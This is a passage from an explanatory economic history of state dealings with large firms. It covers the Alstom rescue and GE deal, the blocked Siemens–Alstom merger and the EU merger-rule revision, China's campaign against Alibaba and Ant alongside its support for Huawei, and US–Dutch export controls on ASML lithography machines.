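The profit does not prove that the rescue was a good bet. If Alstom had failed, the state could have lost its €700 million and up to €1.25 billion on the guarantees. With a gain of €1.3 billion or a loss of €1.95 billion, the state needed a 60 percent chance of success to break even, before counting jobs and taxes. Private lenders would not take the risk alone. But the Commission's deadline committed France to leave Alstom, while the Korea Development Bank stayed in Daewoo's shipyard for 22 years.

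### General Electric and the limits of a promise

By 2014 demand for power stations in Europe had slumped, and Alstom was short of cash again. In April news leaked that GE wanted to buy its energy business, about 70 percent of the company, for €12.35 billion. The state no longer owned shares, and French law required government approval of foreign buyers mainly in defence and security. On 14 May the government extended this requirement by decree to energy, transport, water, telecommunications and public health. Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan then made a rival offer.

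The decree required GE to get the government's approval for the purchase, and the rival offer gave the government an alternative to GE. Both strengthened the state's bargaining position. GE agreed to put the power-grid, renewable-energy and nuclear-turbine businesses into joint ventures with Alstom, to give the state veto rights over nuclear matters, and to sell its own rail-signalling business to Alstom. It also promised to create 1,000 net new jobs in France by the end of 2018 and to pay a penalty of €50,000 for each job it fell short. The Commission cleared the purchase in 2015 after GE agreed to sell part of Alstom's gas-turbine business to Ansaldo of Italy.

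Alstom was also under investigation in the United States for bribery. It pleaded guilty in December 2014 and agreed to pay $772 million. Some French politicians believe this pressure drove its managers to sell to an American company, but the managers denied it.

GE had added only 25 jobs by the deadline, so the state made it pay a €50 million penalty. This was too small to change GE's behaviour. It came to 0.4 percent of the price GE had offered, and the €50,000 charged for each missing job was roughly what an industrial worker in France costs an employer for a year. If GE had no work for an extra employee, paying the penalty was cheaper than keeping that person for two years.

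The joint ventures ended in 2018, when Alstom used its right to sell its shares in them to GE. That year GE wrote off about $22 billion on its power business, much of it connected with Alstom. Alstom's shareholders had sold at a good price. GE then cut jobs in Belfort, the centre of French turbine making.

The state's veto rights let it block some of GE's decisions about the nuclear-turbine business, but not force GE to invest in it. President Emmanuel Macron, who had approved the sale to GE as economy minister in 2014, announced in Belfort in February 2022 that the electricity company EDF would buy the business. France was planning at least six new reactors and wanted control of the turbines. EDF, by then wholly state-owned, completed the purchase in May 2024.

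### The merger that two governments wanted

In September 2017 Siemens and Alstom agreed to combine their rail businesses in a company that Siemens would control. The French and German governments supported the plan. Politicians compared it with Airbus, although Airbus had added a competitor to its industry and this merger would remove one.

The Commission blocked the merger on 6 February 2019. Such decisions were rare. The competition commissioner, Vestager (2019), counted nine prohibitions in ten years, against more than 3,000 approvals, in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens*. The Commission found that the merged company would face no competition in some signalling markets and would dominate the market for very high-speed trains, which run at about 300 kilometres an hour or more. Signalling systems keep trains a safe distance apart, and a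 railway cannot easily change supplier once it has installed one.

Siemens and Alstom argued that they needed to be larger to compete with CRRC, China's state-owned train maker. The Commission found that no Chinese supplier had bid for a signalling contract in Europe, and it considered Chinese entry into very high-speed trains highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Siemens (2019) called the two companies' concessions "extensive in scope" and said credible European buyers were interested in the businesses on offer. But the companies' offer for very high-speed trains was either a model that could not reach those speeds or a licence with many restrictions. Spain's competition authority, CNMC (2019), agreed with the Commission that the concessions did not solve the problem.

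Bombardier (2019), a Canadian company that was then the third large supplier in Europe, welcomed the decision. Its support is weak evidence that the merger would have raised prices, because competitors usually gain when a merged company charges more. Bombardier had more to fear if the merger made Siemens and Alstom cheaper or let them shut it out of contracts. Complaints from railways are stronger evidence, because railways would have paid the higher prices.

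### Scale against competition

The arguments for scale and for competition can both be right about the same merger. Suppose three European companies can build a train at costs of 90, 100 and 110, and the company with the lowest cost wins each contract by bidding just below the next-lowest cost. The first two merge, and sharing their research cuts their cost to 85. Abroad, the European companies also face a Chinese company whose cost is 88.

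| | Contract in Europe | Contract abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | A European company wins at about 100 | The Chinese company wins at about 90 |
| After the merger | The merged company wins at about 110 | The merged company wins at about 88 |

Europe gains export orders, but its own railways pay 10 percent more. Trains have become cheaper to build, but the merged company does not pass on the saving because it only has to beat a competitor whose cost is 110. If the Chinese company also bid in Europe, the price there would be about 88 and the merger would not harm railways, so the likelihood of Chinese entry mattered a great deal.

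The example assumes that merging cuts costs enough to win contracts abroad. That was uncertain, because much of CRRC's size comes from its home market, which a European merger would not have opened. If the saving had been only 1, the merged company would still have lost the foreign contract and European railways would still have paid 110.

The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, called the veto an economic and political mistake that would "serve China's economic and industrial interests", according to Railnews' *Alstom-Siemens merger decision is ‘setback’* (2019). Two weeks later he and his German counterpart, Peter Altmaier, published a manifesto for European industrial policy. They noted that only five of the world's 40 largest companies were European. They asked the Commission to give more weight to global and future competition, and to consider how far foreign competitors depend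 on state support. They also suggested letting member states' ministers overrule the Commission in defined cases.

### What happened after the veto

The Commission's forecast about China has mostly held. CRRC bought a German maker of shunting locomotives in 2020 and has sold some ordinary passenger trains in the EU, but by the middle of the decade it had sold no very high-speed trains there. Chinese signalling has reached Europe on the Belgrade–Budapest railway, which Chinese loans financed. In 2024 CRRC withdrew from a Bulgarian tender after the Commission opened an investigation under a new law against foreign subsidies. That law lets the EU act against state-backed competitors without allowing a merger that removes a European one. Supporters of the merger can reply that trains run for 30 years or more, so a few years without Chinese entry prove little.

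Alstom soon grew by another route, buying Bombardier's rail business in January 2021 for about €5.5 billion. The Commission had cleared the deal on condition that Alstom sell a factory in Alsace and some train models. The purchase made Alstom the world's second-largest rail supplier after CRRC, but it also brought many loss-making contracts. In October 2023 Alstom's shares fell by more than a third in a day after it warned that it would spend far more cash than it earned. To cut its debt, it issued €1 billion of new shares in 2024 and sold an American signalling business.

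In the year to March 2025, Alstom had sales of €18.5 billion, more than its planned merger with Siemens would have produced, and an operating margin of 6.4 percent. Siemens's rail business was much smaller and had a margin of about 9 percent. Greater size did not make Alstom stronger than Siemens, but Alstom grew by buying a troubled company, which is not a fair test of merging two healthy ones. Siemens's results are better evidence against the claim that neither company could prosper alone.

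### Rewriting the merger rules

In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, strengthened the case for champions in a report on European competitiveness. He argued that regulators should look further ahead when they judge mergers, and that companies should be able to defend a merger by showing it would help them innovate. On 30 April 2026 the Commission published draft merger guidelines, the largest revision of its approach in more than two decades.

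The Commission may still block a merger only if it would significantly impede effective competition. But the draft has 15 pages on the benefits companies can claim, up from two, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal An Evolution In EU Merger Control*, and recognises wider benefits to society. It does not give politicians the power to overrule the Commission, which the manifesto had wanted. The Brussels Times' *EU drafts stricter merger rules to tackle 'killer acquisitions' and market power* (2026) reports that the draft does explain when member states may intervene against mergers that would otherwise be cleared.

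It is unclear how much the draft would have helped Siemens and Alstom. In the example above, the merged company's workers and shareholders gain from exports while European railways pay more. Lawyers quoted in The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* point out that companies must still show that the benefits reach the customers who would otherwise lose. If the Commission applies that requirement strictly, the merger in the example fails. Counting benefits to society more broadly would make the merger easier to approve, but the railways would still pay more.

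Consumer advocates think the rules were already too loose. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between price and cost. An average doesn't show whether a particular merger would help, but it is a reason to ask for strong evidence from companies that promise their merger will increase innovation.

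Late in 2026 the Commission was close to adopting the final text. *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* (Meyring, Hoolihan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commissioner Teresa Ribera had said officials were already applying the new approach. The most prominent test of that approach is Project Bromo, a plan by Airbus, Thales of France and Leonardo of Italy to combine their satellite businesses, announced in October 2025. The new company would have about 25,000 employees and sales of about €6.5 billion. Airbus would own 35 percent and the others 32.5 percent each.

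The companies say they need scale to compete with SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite network. But SpaceX also builds and launches its own rockets, and Bromo leaves rockets out, as Berliner Zeitung's *Konkurrenz für Musks SpaceX* notes, so merging satellite makers would not reproduce SpaceX's main cost advantage. The merger could still save money if the partners now duplicate research and run half-empty factories.

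Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the satellite joint venture Bromo in September, before the companies had formally submitted it to her officials for review. Ribera replied that political support did not suspend the rules. The French government wants the company to keep its activities in Europe, preserve jobs and protect critical technologies, according to Boursorama's *Paris pose ses conditions à la coentreprise satellitaire Bromo*. GE's record suggests that a company is unlikely to keep a promise on jobs if breaking it costs less.

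The companies expected to submit the merger in early December 2026 and the merged business to begin operating in 2027. OHB, a German satellite maker that fears for its supply chain, is considering legal action if the Commission approves the merger. Bernd Meyring of the law firm Linklaters expects judges to exercise "very limited" control over how the Commission weighs a merger's benefits against its harm, while Marta Sendrowicz of A&O Shearman considers the risk of a court challenge "absolutely substantial".

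## China's treatment of Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei

China's leaders face no domestic check comparable to the European Commission, which blocked the merger of Siemens and Alstom despite French and German support. Chinese courts rarely overrule government agencies. From late 2020, China's leaders cracked down on the country's largest internet companies, including Alibaba, which runs the biggest online marketplaces, and Ant Group, its payments and lending affiliate. During the same years, they helped Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, survive American sanctions.

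### How Ant grew

The scholar Lizhi Liu finds it puzzling that China's authoritarian government let private online platforms, which connect buyers with sellers or borrowers with banks, become so powerful. In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, she argues that platforms took over tasks the state would otherwise have to do, and that the government deliberately held back from regulating them. Officials also wanted growth that relied less on investment and exports. Zhang (2022) adds in *Agility Over Stability* that the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, kept American rivals out of China.

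Ant began with Alipay, a payment app, and used it to sell loans, insurance and investment funds to hundreds of millions of people. Banks supplied about 98 percent of the money for the loans, and Ant earned fees for finding and assessing the borrowers. Because Ant bore only about 2 percent of the losses when loans weren't repaid, it had little reason to refuse risky borrowers.

Almost 90 percent of Ant's revenue came from financial services, but it presented itself as a technology company. Unlike banks, technology companies do not have to hold capital against their loans. Investors also paid about four times as much for each yuan of a technology company's profit as they did for a bank's.

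The central bank, which might have to rescue banks that lent through Ant, had been drafting stricter rules since 2018. But the securities regulator wanted large companies to list on Shanghai's new technology market instead of in New York, so it hurried Ant's application through.

### Ma's speech and the halted listing

Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, the largest share sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, spoke to leading financial officials at a conference in Shanghai. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality", meaning they lent only against collateral, and called for credit based on data instead, according to The Asset. In the Newcastle Herald's translation, he warned that "we cannot use yesterday's way to manage the future."

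A newspaper linked to the central bank rebutted Ma's argument on three successive days. On 31 October a committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat all similar financial businesses alike. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan they offered jointly with a bank. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans and supplied about 2 percent of that itself, or 43 billion yuan. A 30 percent share would have been about 645 billion. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing.

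### The tools, from fastest to slowest

| Tool | Example | How long it took | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Ant's listing | 10 days after Ma's speech | Ant did not get its $34 billion |
| Investigation | Alibaba, from 24 December 2020 | Felt the same day | Alibaba's American shares fell 13 percent |
| Fine | Alibaba, 10 April 2021 | 107 days after the investigation began | 18.2 billion yuan |
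| Restructuring | Ant, ordered in April 2021 | About 27 months | Separate, licensed lending business; Ma gave up control |
| State stake | ByteDance, 2021 | No end date | A state-appointed director |

Suspending a listing was quick because the state only had to withhold permission. Alipay kept handling payments, so the public lost no service it was already using. The action against Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, followed the same pattern. Regulators had reportedly suggested that Didi postpone its share sale in New York, but it went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review. It then had app stores remove Didi's app and stopped the company from registering new users, but existing customers could still order cars.

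An investigation harms a company through the uncertainty it creates. Alibaba's shares fell 13 percent on the day regulators opened their investigation, erasing about $90 billion in market value, more than thirty times the eventual fine. The shares rose more than 6 percent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after regulators announced the fine, because investors had feared worse.

Alibaba had required merchants to "choose one from two", which barred those on its platforms from also selling on a competitor's. The fine equalled 4 percent of its 2019 revenue in China, according to China Justice Observer, and the law allowed up to 10 percent. It amounted to roughly an eighth of a year's profit. The previous record antitrust fine, from 2015, was 6.088 billion yuan, according to the law firm Han Kun. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* notes that regulators announced the fine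 four days after presenting their charges, because the company had waived its right to a defence and a hearing. Boeing's criminal case, by comparison, took years. Alibaba publicly thanked its regulator. It also had to report on its compliance for three years, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Two days after fining Alibaba, officials ordered Ant to restructure. It had to separate its loans from its payment app, move its lending into a licensed company with its own capital, and apply to become a financial holding company under the central bank. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10 percent of the new lender. In January 2023 Ma cut his voting rights in Ant from about 53 percent to about 6 percent. Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan that July and declared most of the problems solved. The same month Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued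 the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its valuation in the planned 2020 listing.

State stakes cost the government little. In 2021 a state-backed fund paid 2 million yuan, or about $300,000, for 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State-backed investors in Alibaba's and Weibo's media businesses received similar rights. Chinese officials call these holdings special management shares, and foreigners usually call them golden shares. They let the state intervene from inside a company before it does something that an agency would have to punish.

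### The easing and Ma's return

In April 2022, with cities in lockdown over Covid and the economy slowing, the Communist Party's leadership promised to support the "healthy development" of platforms. Urban youth unemployment reached almost 20 percent that summer. Regulators fined Didi 8 billion yuan in July 2022, after it left the New York exchange at less than a fifth of its original share price. They let it register new users again in January 2023. In August 2024 the antitrust authority said that Alibaba had completed its three years of corrections.

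*Jack Ma makes rare speech at Ant Group's 20th anniversary* (Zhou) reports that Ma spoke at the event that December, the first time he had addressed the company since the listing failed. On 17 February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row but did not speak, while Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was among the six who did. The next month, the South China Morning Post (2025) reported that senior officials had made a string of supportive comments about platforms, which they hoped would increase consumption and employment during the trade war with the United States.

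### Financial risk, market power or political control?

Financial risk is the best explanation for the case against Ant. The central bank had wanted tighter rules for two years before Ma's speech, and many online lenders in China had recently collapsed, with losses in the billions. But financial risk cannot explain the fine on Alibaba's marketplace or the review of Didi.

Concern about market power could explain the cases against Alibaba and Meituan, a food-delivery company that regulators fined 3.4 billion yuan in 2021 for restrictions on merchants similar to Alibaba's. But regulators had mostly ignored complaints about these practices for years. The review of Didi concerned data that American authorities might obtain through its New York listing.

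The argument that Beijing's motive was political control rests on timing. Regulators stopped Ant's listing ten days after Jack Ma, its founder, publicly insulted them, although they had known about its business model for years. Some commentators also suspected a factional struggle, because politically connected families were thought to own shares in Ant. But Beijing also changed the rules for food couriers, game companies and private tutors, which it would not have needed to do just to silence Ma.

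Zhang combines these motives to explain why regulators waited so long. Chinese leaders cannot follow every industry, so they delegate to specialised agencies, whose officials depend on those leaders for promotion. While the leaders were praising platforms as a source of growth, officials who attacked the platforms risked their careers. Complaints from merchants and drivers therefore reached the top slowly, and companies exploited the delay by lobbying and by playing agencies against each other. In her account, Ma's speech ended the delay and set off the campaign, because the regulators he had attacked took their case to the leadership. Once the leaders had signalled a change, every agency had a reason to appear strict, and no court was likely to restrain it.

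Zhang's later book *High Wire* (2024) argues that harsh campaigns damage investors' confidence, which then gives the state a reason to intervene again. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she describes repeated cycles of easing and tightening. Regulators tightened again from October 2025, this time to curb price wars, starting with hotels and restaurants. Caixin Global (2026) reports a list of 49 prohibited practices, including manipulating platform rules and controlling merchants' prices. A published list gives companies much more warning than Ant had, so the new campaign supports Zhang's prediction of tightening better than her prediction of sudden shocks.

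In a review of *High Wire*, Yeo doubts that AI regulators will be as cautious as Zhang expects, because the internet regulator strictly controls online content and uses golden shares. The theory is also hard to test. It predicts a reversal but not its timing, so almost any easing or tightening can count as support.

### What the campaign cost

Alibaba's American shares fell about 80 percent between 27 October 2020 and 24 October 2022. The Nasdaq Composite, an index that includes most large American technology companies, fell about 4 percent over the same period, so a worldwide slump in technology shares explains little of the loss. Across China's technology industry, investors lost more than $1 trillion.

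The campaign did not cause all of this. China also had a property crisis and long lockdowns, and American regulators threatened to delist Chinese companies from New York's stock exchanges. The second date was also an unusually bad day for Chinese shares, which sold off sharply after Xi announced a new leadership team of allies. Single-day reactions, such as the 13 percent drop on news of the investigation, isolate the campaign's effect better, but they miss losses that build up slowly.

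Competitors also took customers from Alibaba. Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace under the same regulators, grew so fast that its parent company was briefly worth more than Alibaba in late 2023. The ban on "choose one from two" may have helped it by letting merchants sell on both platforms. If so, part of Alibaba's loss was a gain for its rivals and their customers, which is what antitrust enforcement is meant to achieve.

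The evidence on new companies is harder to interpret. The data firm IT Juzi counted 51,302 start-ups founded in China in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. But the decline began before the crackdown, and young companies often appear in such databases only after they raise money, so the counts for the latest years are too low. Zhang found that the crackdown also moved investors from consumer businesses towards technologies that China needs to compete with the United States, according to a summary by the NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes ties with China. Beijing wanted that shift, so it may have regarded some of the lost investment in shopping and delivery apps as a benefit.

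### How much the state gave Huawei

Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support. That included about $46 billion in loans, credit lines and other financing from state lenders, $25 billion in tax savings and smaller sums in grants and discounted land. Huawei replied that it had received no special treatment, that its own operations had supplied nearly 90 percent of its capital, and that research grants had come to less than 0.3 percent of its revenue over ten years.

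Both sides can be roughly right, because they count different things. The $75 billion includes both the face value of credit and the tax that Huawei did not have to pay. As with launch aid, credit is a subsidy only to the extent that its terms are better than the market's. If Huawei and its customers had drawn the whole $46 billion at 3 percentage points below the market rate, they would have saved about $1.4 billion a year. The tax breaks were mostly open to any Chinese technology company, though few companies were large enough to save as much. Huawei's figure for research grants leaves out credit. State banks lent to telephone companies abroad to buy Huawei's equipment, which helped Huawei win orders even though the money never appeared in its accounts as aid.

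Huawei's ownership is also in dispute. The company says it belongs to its employees, with Ren holding about 1 percent. The scholars Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that a trade union committee holds the rest and that employees have only a right to share in profits. They concluded that the state might effectively own the company, since Chinese unions answer to the party. But ownership is a poor guide to who makes a company's decisions, since the state had a large influence over Alibaba without owning it.

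### Sanctions and the foreign direct product rule

In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and Ren's daughter, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later and released them in September 2021, when a deferred prosecution agreement with American prosecutors let Meng go home. Beijing took great diplomatic risks for a Huawei executive at about the time it was forcing Ma out of public life.

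In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei's new phones came without Google's apps, and few people outside China wanted them. But Huawei had stockpiled components, and foreign chipmakers could still supply it without a licence as long as American components made up no more than a quarter of a product's value.

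The US foreign direct product rule applies export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In May 2020 Washington extended it to chips that Huawei had designed and foreign factories had made with American tools. Since every advanced factory used such tools, Huawei's advanced chips now needed a licence even if they contained no American parts. Huawei could still buy chips that others had designed, so in August the Commerce Department extended the rule to those as well. TSMC, which had made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying it in mid-September.

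In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of more than 30 dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen, reportedly for 100 billion yuan. Huawei kept no shares, so Honor could buy foreign chips again. The sale saved Honor's business and brought Huawei needed cash, but Huawei's revenue still fell 29 percent in 2021.

### Recovery

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC, a state-backed Chinese manufacturer, had made on older machines. That year an American industry association, which had its own interest in the matter, claimed that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state funds to build its own chip factories. The Standard's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36pc on rising costs, R&D spending* (2026) puts Huawei's 2025 revenue at 880.9 billion yuan, just below its 2020 record of 891 billion.

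Huawei's recovery has been expensive. In the first half of 2026 its revenue rose 9.6 percent but its net profit fell 36 percent, and it spent 25.9 percent of its revenue on research and development. Huawei now has to develop much of what Chinese technology companies with access to foreign suppliers can buy.

Huawei sold the most phones in China in the third quarter of 2026, with 21.1 percent of the market, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Its shipments rose 17.3 percent while the market shrank 15.4 percent. Honor had 13 percent, which gave the two companies about a third of the market together. Huawei had more than 40 percent in 2020, when it still owned Honor.

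Estimates differ on whether Nvidia or Huawei leads China's AI chip market. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors in China, a 34 percent share, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent, according to IDC data in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). In October Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that its Ascend chips were now ahead, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu may be right about more recent months, but he relied on Huawei's own data and conceded that Nvidia's sales are hard to measure.

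Unit counts also overstate Huawei's position, because its chips are less powerful than Nvidia's. If one Nvidia chip did the work of two of Huawei's, Nvidia would have supplied about 2.4 times as much computing power as Huawei in the first half of the year, though it supplied only 1.2 times as many chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) likewise finds that Chinese suppliers lead in volume but Nvidia is still ahead in the chips that train the most capable models.

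### Did Huawei gain a say over policy?

Before the US sanctions, Huawei bought the best chips and software it could find, usually from abroad. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry, but Chinese chipmakers lacked a large, demanding customer to learn from. Huawei became that customer when the sanctions cut it off from foreign suppliers, and its orders and engineers now support SMIC and many Chinese makers of tools and materials.

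In the bargaining example from the first section, the state could get 20 without a deal and the firm could get 50, so 30 depended on a deal. In that example, the sanctions might reduce what Huawei could get abroad from 50 to 10. They also made it dangerous for Beijing to rely on foreign chips, which might lower what it could get without Huawei from 20 to −20. A deal would still give the state 35 and the firm 65, but the amount that depends on it would rise from 30 to 110, so a break between them would do far more damage.

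Some evidence suggests Huawei has gained influence. Beijing requires Chinese companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, which steers them towards domestic suppliers. But the rule also helps Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese chipmakers, and the government had its own reasons to adopt it after Washington repeatedly changed what Nvidia could sell. No public evidence shows that Huawei wrote the policy.

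Huawei's loss of independence is easier to document. China provided about half of its revenue in 2018 and more than 70 percent in 2024. Xu said Huawei could not meet demand even in China and would serve Chinese customers first, with only a few sales abroad. It also depends on factories and credit that the state controls or supports. Huawei has gained a protected market, but it has few alternatives if the government's demands become unreasonable.

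### What Beijing could replace

Beijing treated the three companies differently mostly because it could do without some more easily than others. If Alibaba declined, people could shop on Pinduoduo or JD.com. Ant's loans came mostly from banks, which could lend without it. Ant's payment app, Alipay, was harder to replace because only Tencent's WeChat Pay operated on a similar scale, and regulators were careful to keep Alipay running. Huawei was the only Chinese company that could design advanced phone processors, build complete mobile networks and offer an alternative to Nvidia.

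Foreign pressure may explain part of the difference, because punishing Huawei would have meant helping Washington. But Beijing cracked down on Didi during the same conflict with the United States, partly because Didi had raised money in New York. Loyalty also mattered, and Ren never publicly insulted his regulators. We can't tell how much Beijing would have tolerated if he had.

Beijing could replace any one platform but not all of them at once. When the whole industry stopped growing, China lost jobs and consumption that it could not replace, and the government relented. Korea's government had likewise been able to punish the chaebol one at a time but not together.

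Since then Alibaba has become more useful to Beijing's technology plans. It develops leading AI models, and its chip unit, T-Head, had 7 percent of the Chinese market for AI processors in the first half of 2026, third behind Nvidia and Huawei. The government also has less need to wait for an offence before intervening. Sinica's *The Platform State*, a 2026 podcast with Zhang and the economist Alex Yang, describes how a national AI fund took a small voting stake in the AI developer DeepSeek, which Zhang and Yang argue draws the company towards Chinese chips. It also describes how Meta had to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, and how the government has banned some leading AI researchers from travelling abroad. Such measures weaken the companies' foreign alternatives before any dispute begins.

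## ASML, Dutch export licences and the effort to keep it at home

SMIC makes Huawei's chips largely on machines from ASML, a Dutch company in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. ASML is also the only maker of the newer machines that SMIC has never been able to buy. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the United States has had a growing say in what may go to China. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, and it got much of what it asked for in the Netherlands.

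### How the machine prints a chip

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then remove parts of the coating so that the factory can etch the pattern into the material underneath. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers made this way.

The finest line a machine can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of its light:

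smallest line ≈ *k* × λ / *NA*

Here λ is the wavelength, *NA* (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the process and has a practical lower limit of about 0.3. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines of about 43 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so they can print lines of about 12 nanometres.

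A factory can print finer lines with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slow and the errors add up. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry estimates that about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. At those rates, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each wafer needs more exposures.

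EUV light is hard to produce and to handle. A powerful laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into hot gas that gives off the light. Because air and glass absorb it, the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Two German companies make crucial parts, with TRUMPF supplying the lasers and Zeiss the optics (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013.

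American government laboratories did much of the early EUV research in the 1990s, and the industry group that financed it admitted ASML but not Nikon, its main Japanese competitor. Turning the research into a reliable product took about two more decades, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to speed it up. A second maker would have to repeat that work for a market of a few dozen machines a year, and find an optics supplier comparable to Zeiss. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030.

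### The licence that ran out

EUV machines fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with civilian and military uses. A Dutch exporter applies for a licence from the Central Import and Export Office, part of Dutch customs, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could require an American licence only if the machine exceeded a 25 percent limit on American parts, which later applied to Huawei's foreign suppliers. The Commerce Department audited the machine and, according to one source, found that it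 was below the limit, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch to stop the sale.

American and Dutch defence officials met several times, and in early June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. The licence expired on 30 June with the machine still undelivered. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China could gain from the technology. A renewal would normally have been granted within eight weeks of the expiry, but none was. ASML applied again and was still waiting in January 2020, when the American ambassador publicly confirmed the pressure, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

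The licence expired 18 days before the White House meeting, so the meeting cannot have caused that, but it may explain why the government did not issue a new one. Leaving the application undecided also let the government avoid a formal refusal, which it would have had to justify and which Beijing could have protested against. The loss to ASML was modest, since the machine was worth about 1 percent of its 2019 sales and the company expected its sales of older equipment in China to grow the next year.

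### Restrictions on older machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China, and the toolmakers did not want to lose those customers to foreign competitors. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that the Dutch trade minister announced the Dutch controls in a letter to parliament that named neither the United States nor China. From September 2023 ASML needed a licence to export its NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines outside the EU.

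In October 2023 Washington went further on its own, restricting sales of two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to certain advanced Chinese factories because the machines contained some American parts. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty.

Existing licences did not guarantee that ASML's machines would reach China. Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* cites a Bloomberg report that ASML cancelled some shipments at American officials' request, weeks before the Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024. On 1 January, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two newer models, affecting a small number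 of Chinese customers.

In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines, copying the relevant wording from the US rules. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for these licences, as US regulations allowed. ASML welcomed the change and expected no effect on its finances.

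If the Dutch government had done nothing, American officials would have kept deciding which Dutch machines could go to China. By imposing similar rules itself, it regained the power to decide each licence application, but had to accept most of what Washington wanted.

In April 2024 the Biden administration was also pressing the Dutch to stop ASML from maintaining machines it had already sold, Fortune (2024) reported. Lithography machines gradually become less accurate without calibration, spare parts and software updates. According to Fortune (2025), the two governments reached an informal understanding to limit maintenance, but the Dutch drew back after Donald Trump won the election that November.

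### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would add a deadline to this pressure. As introduced in April, it gives allies 150 days to match American controls and lets the administration extend that period once by up to 90 days. If diplomacy fails, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls. They would cover every immersion DUV machine, as well as servicing, which the bill defines to include remote troubleshooting and staff training.

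The bill would cover foreign products with any American content. If a DUV machine sells for €60 million and contains €6 million of American parts, its American content is 10 percent. That is too little for Washington to claim authority over the machine under the 25 percent rule, which stopped it from blocking the EUV sale directly, but it would be enough under the bill. The bill would also let officials restrict the use of essential components, so they could forbid an American supplier's parts in machines bound for China.

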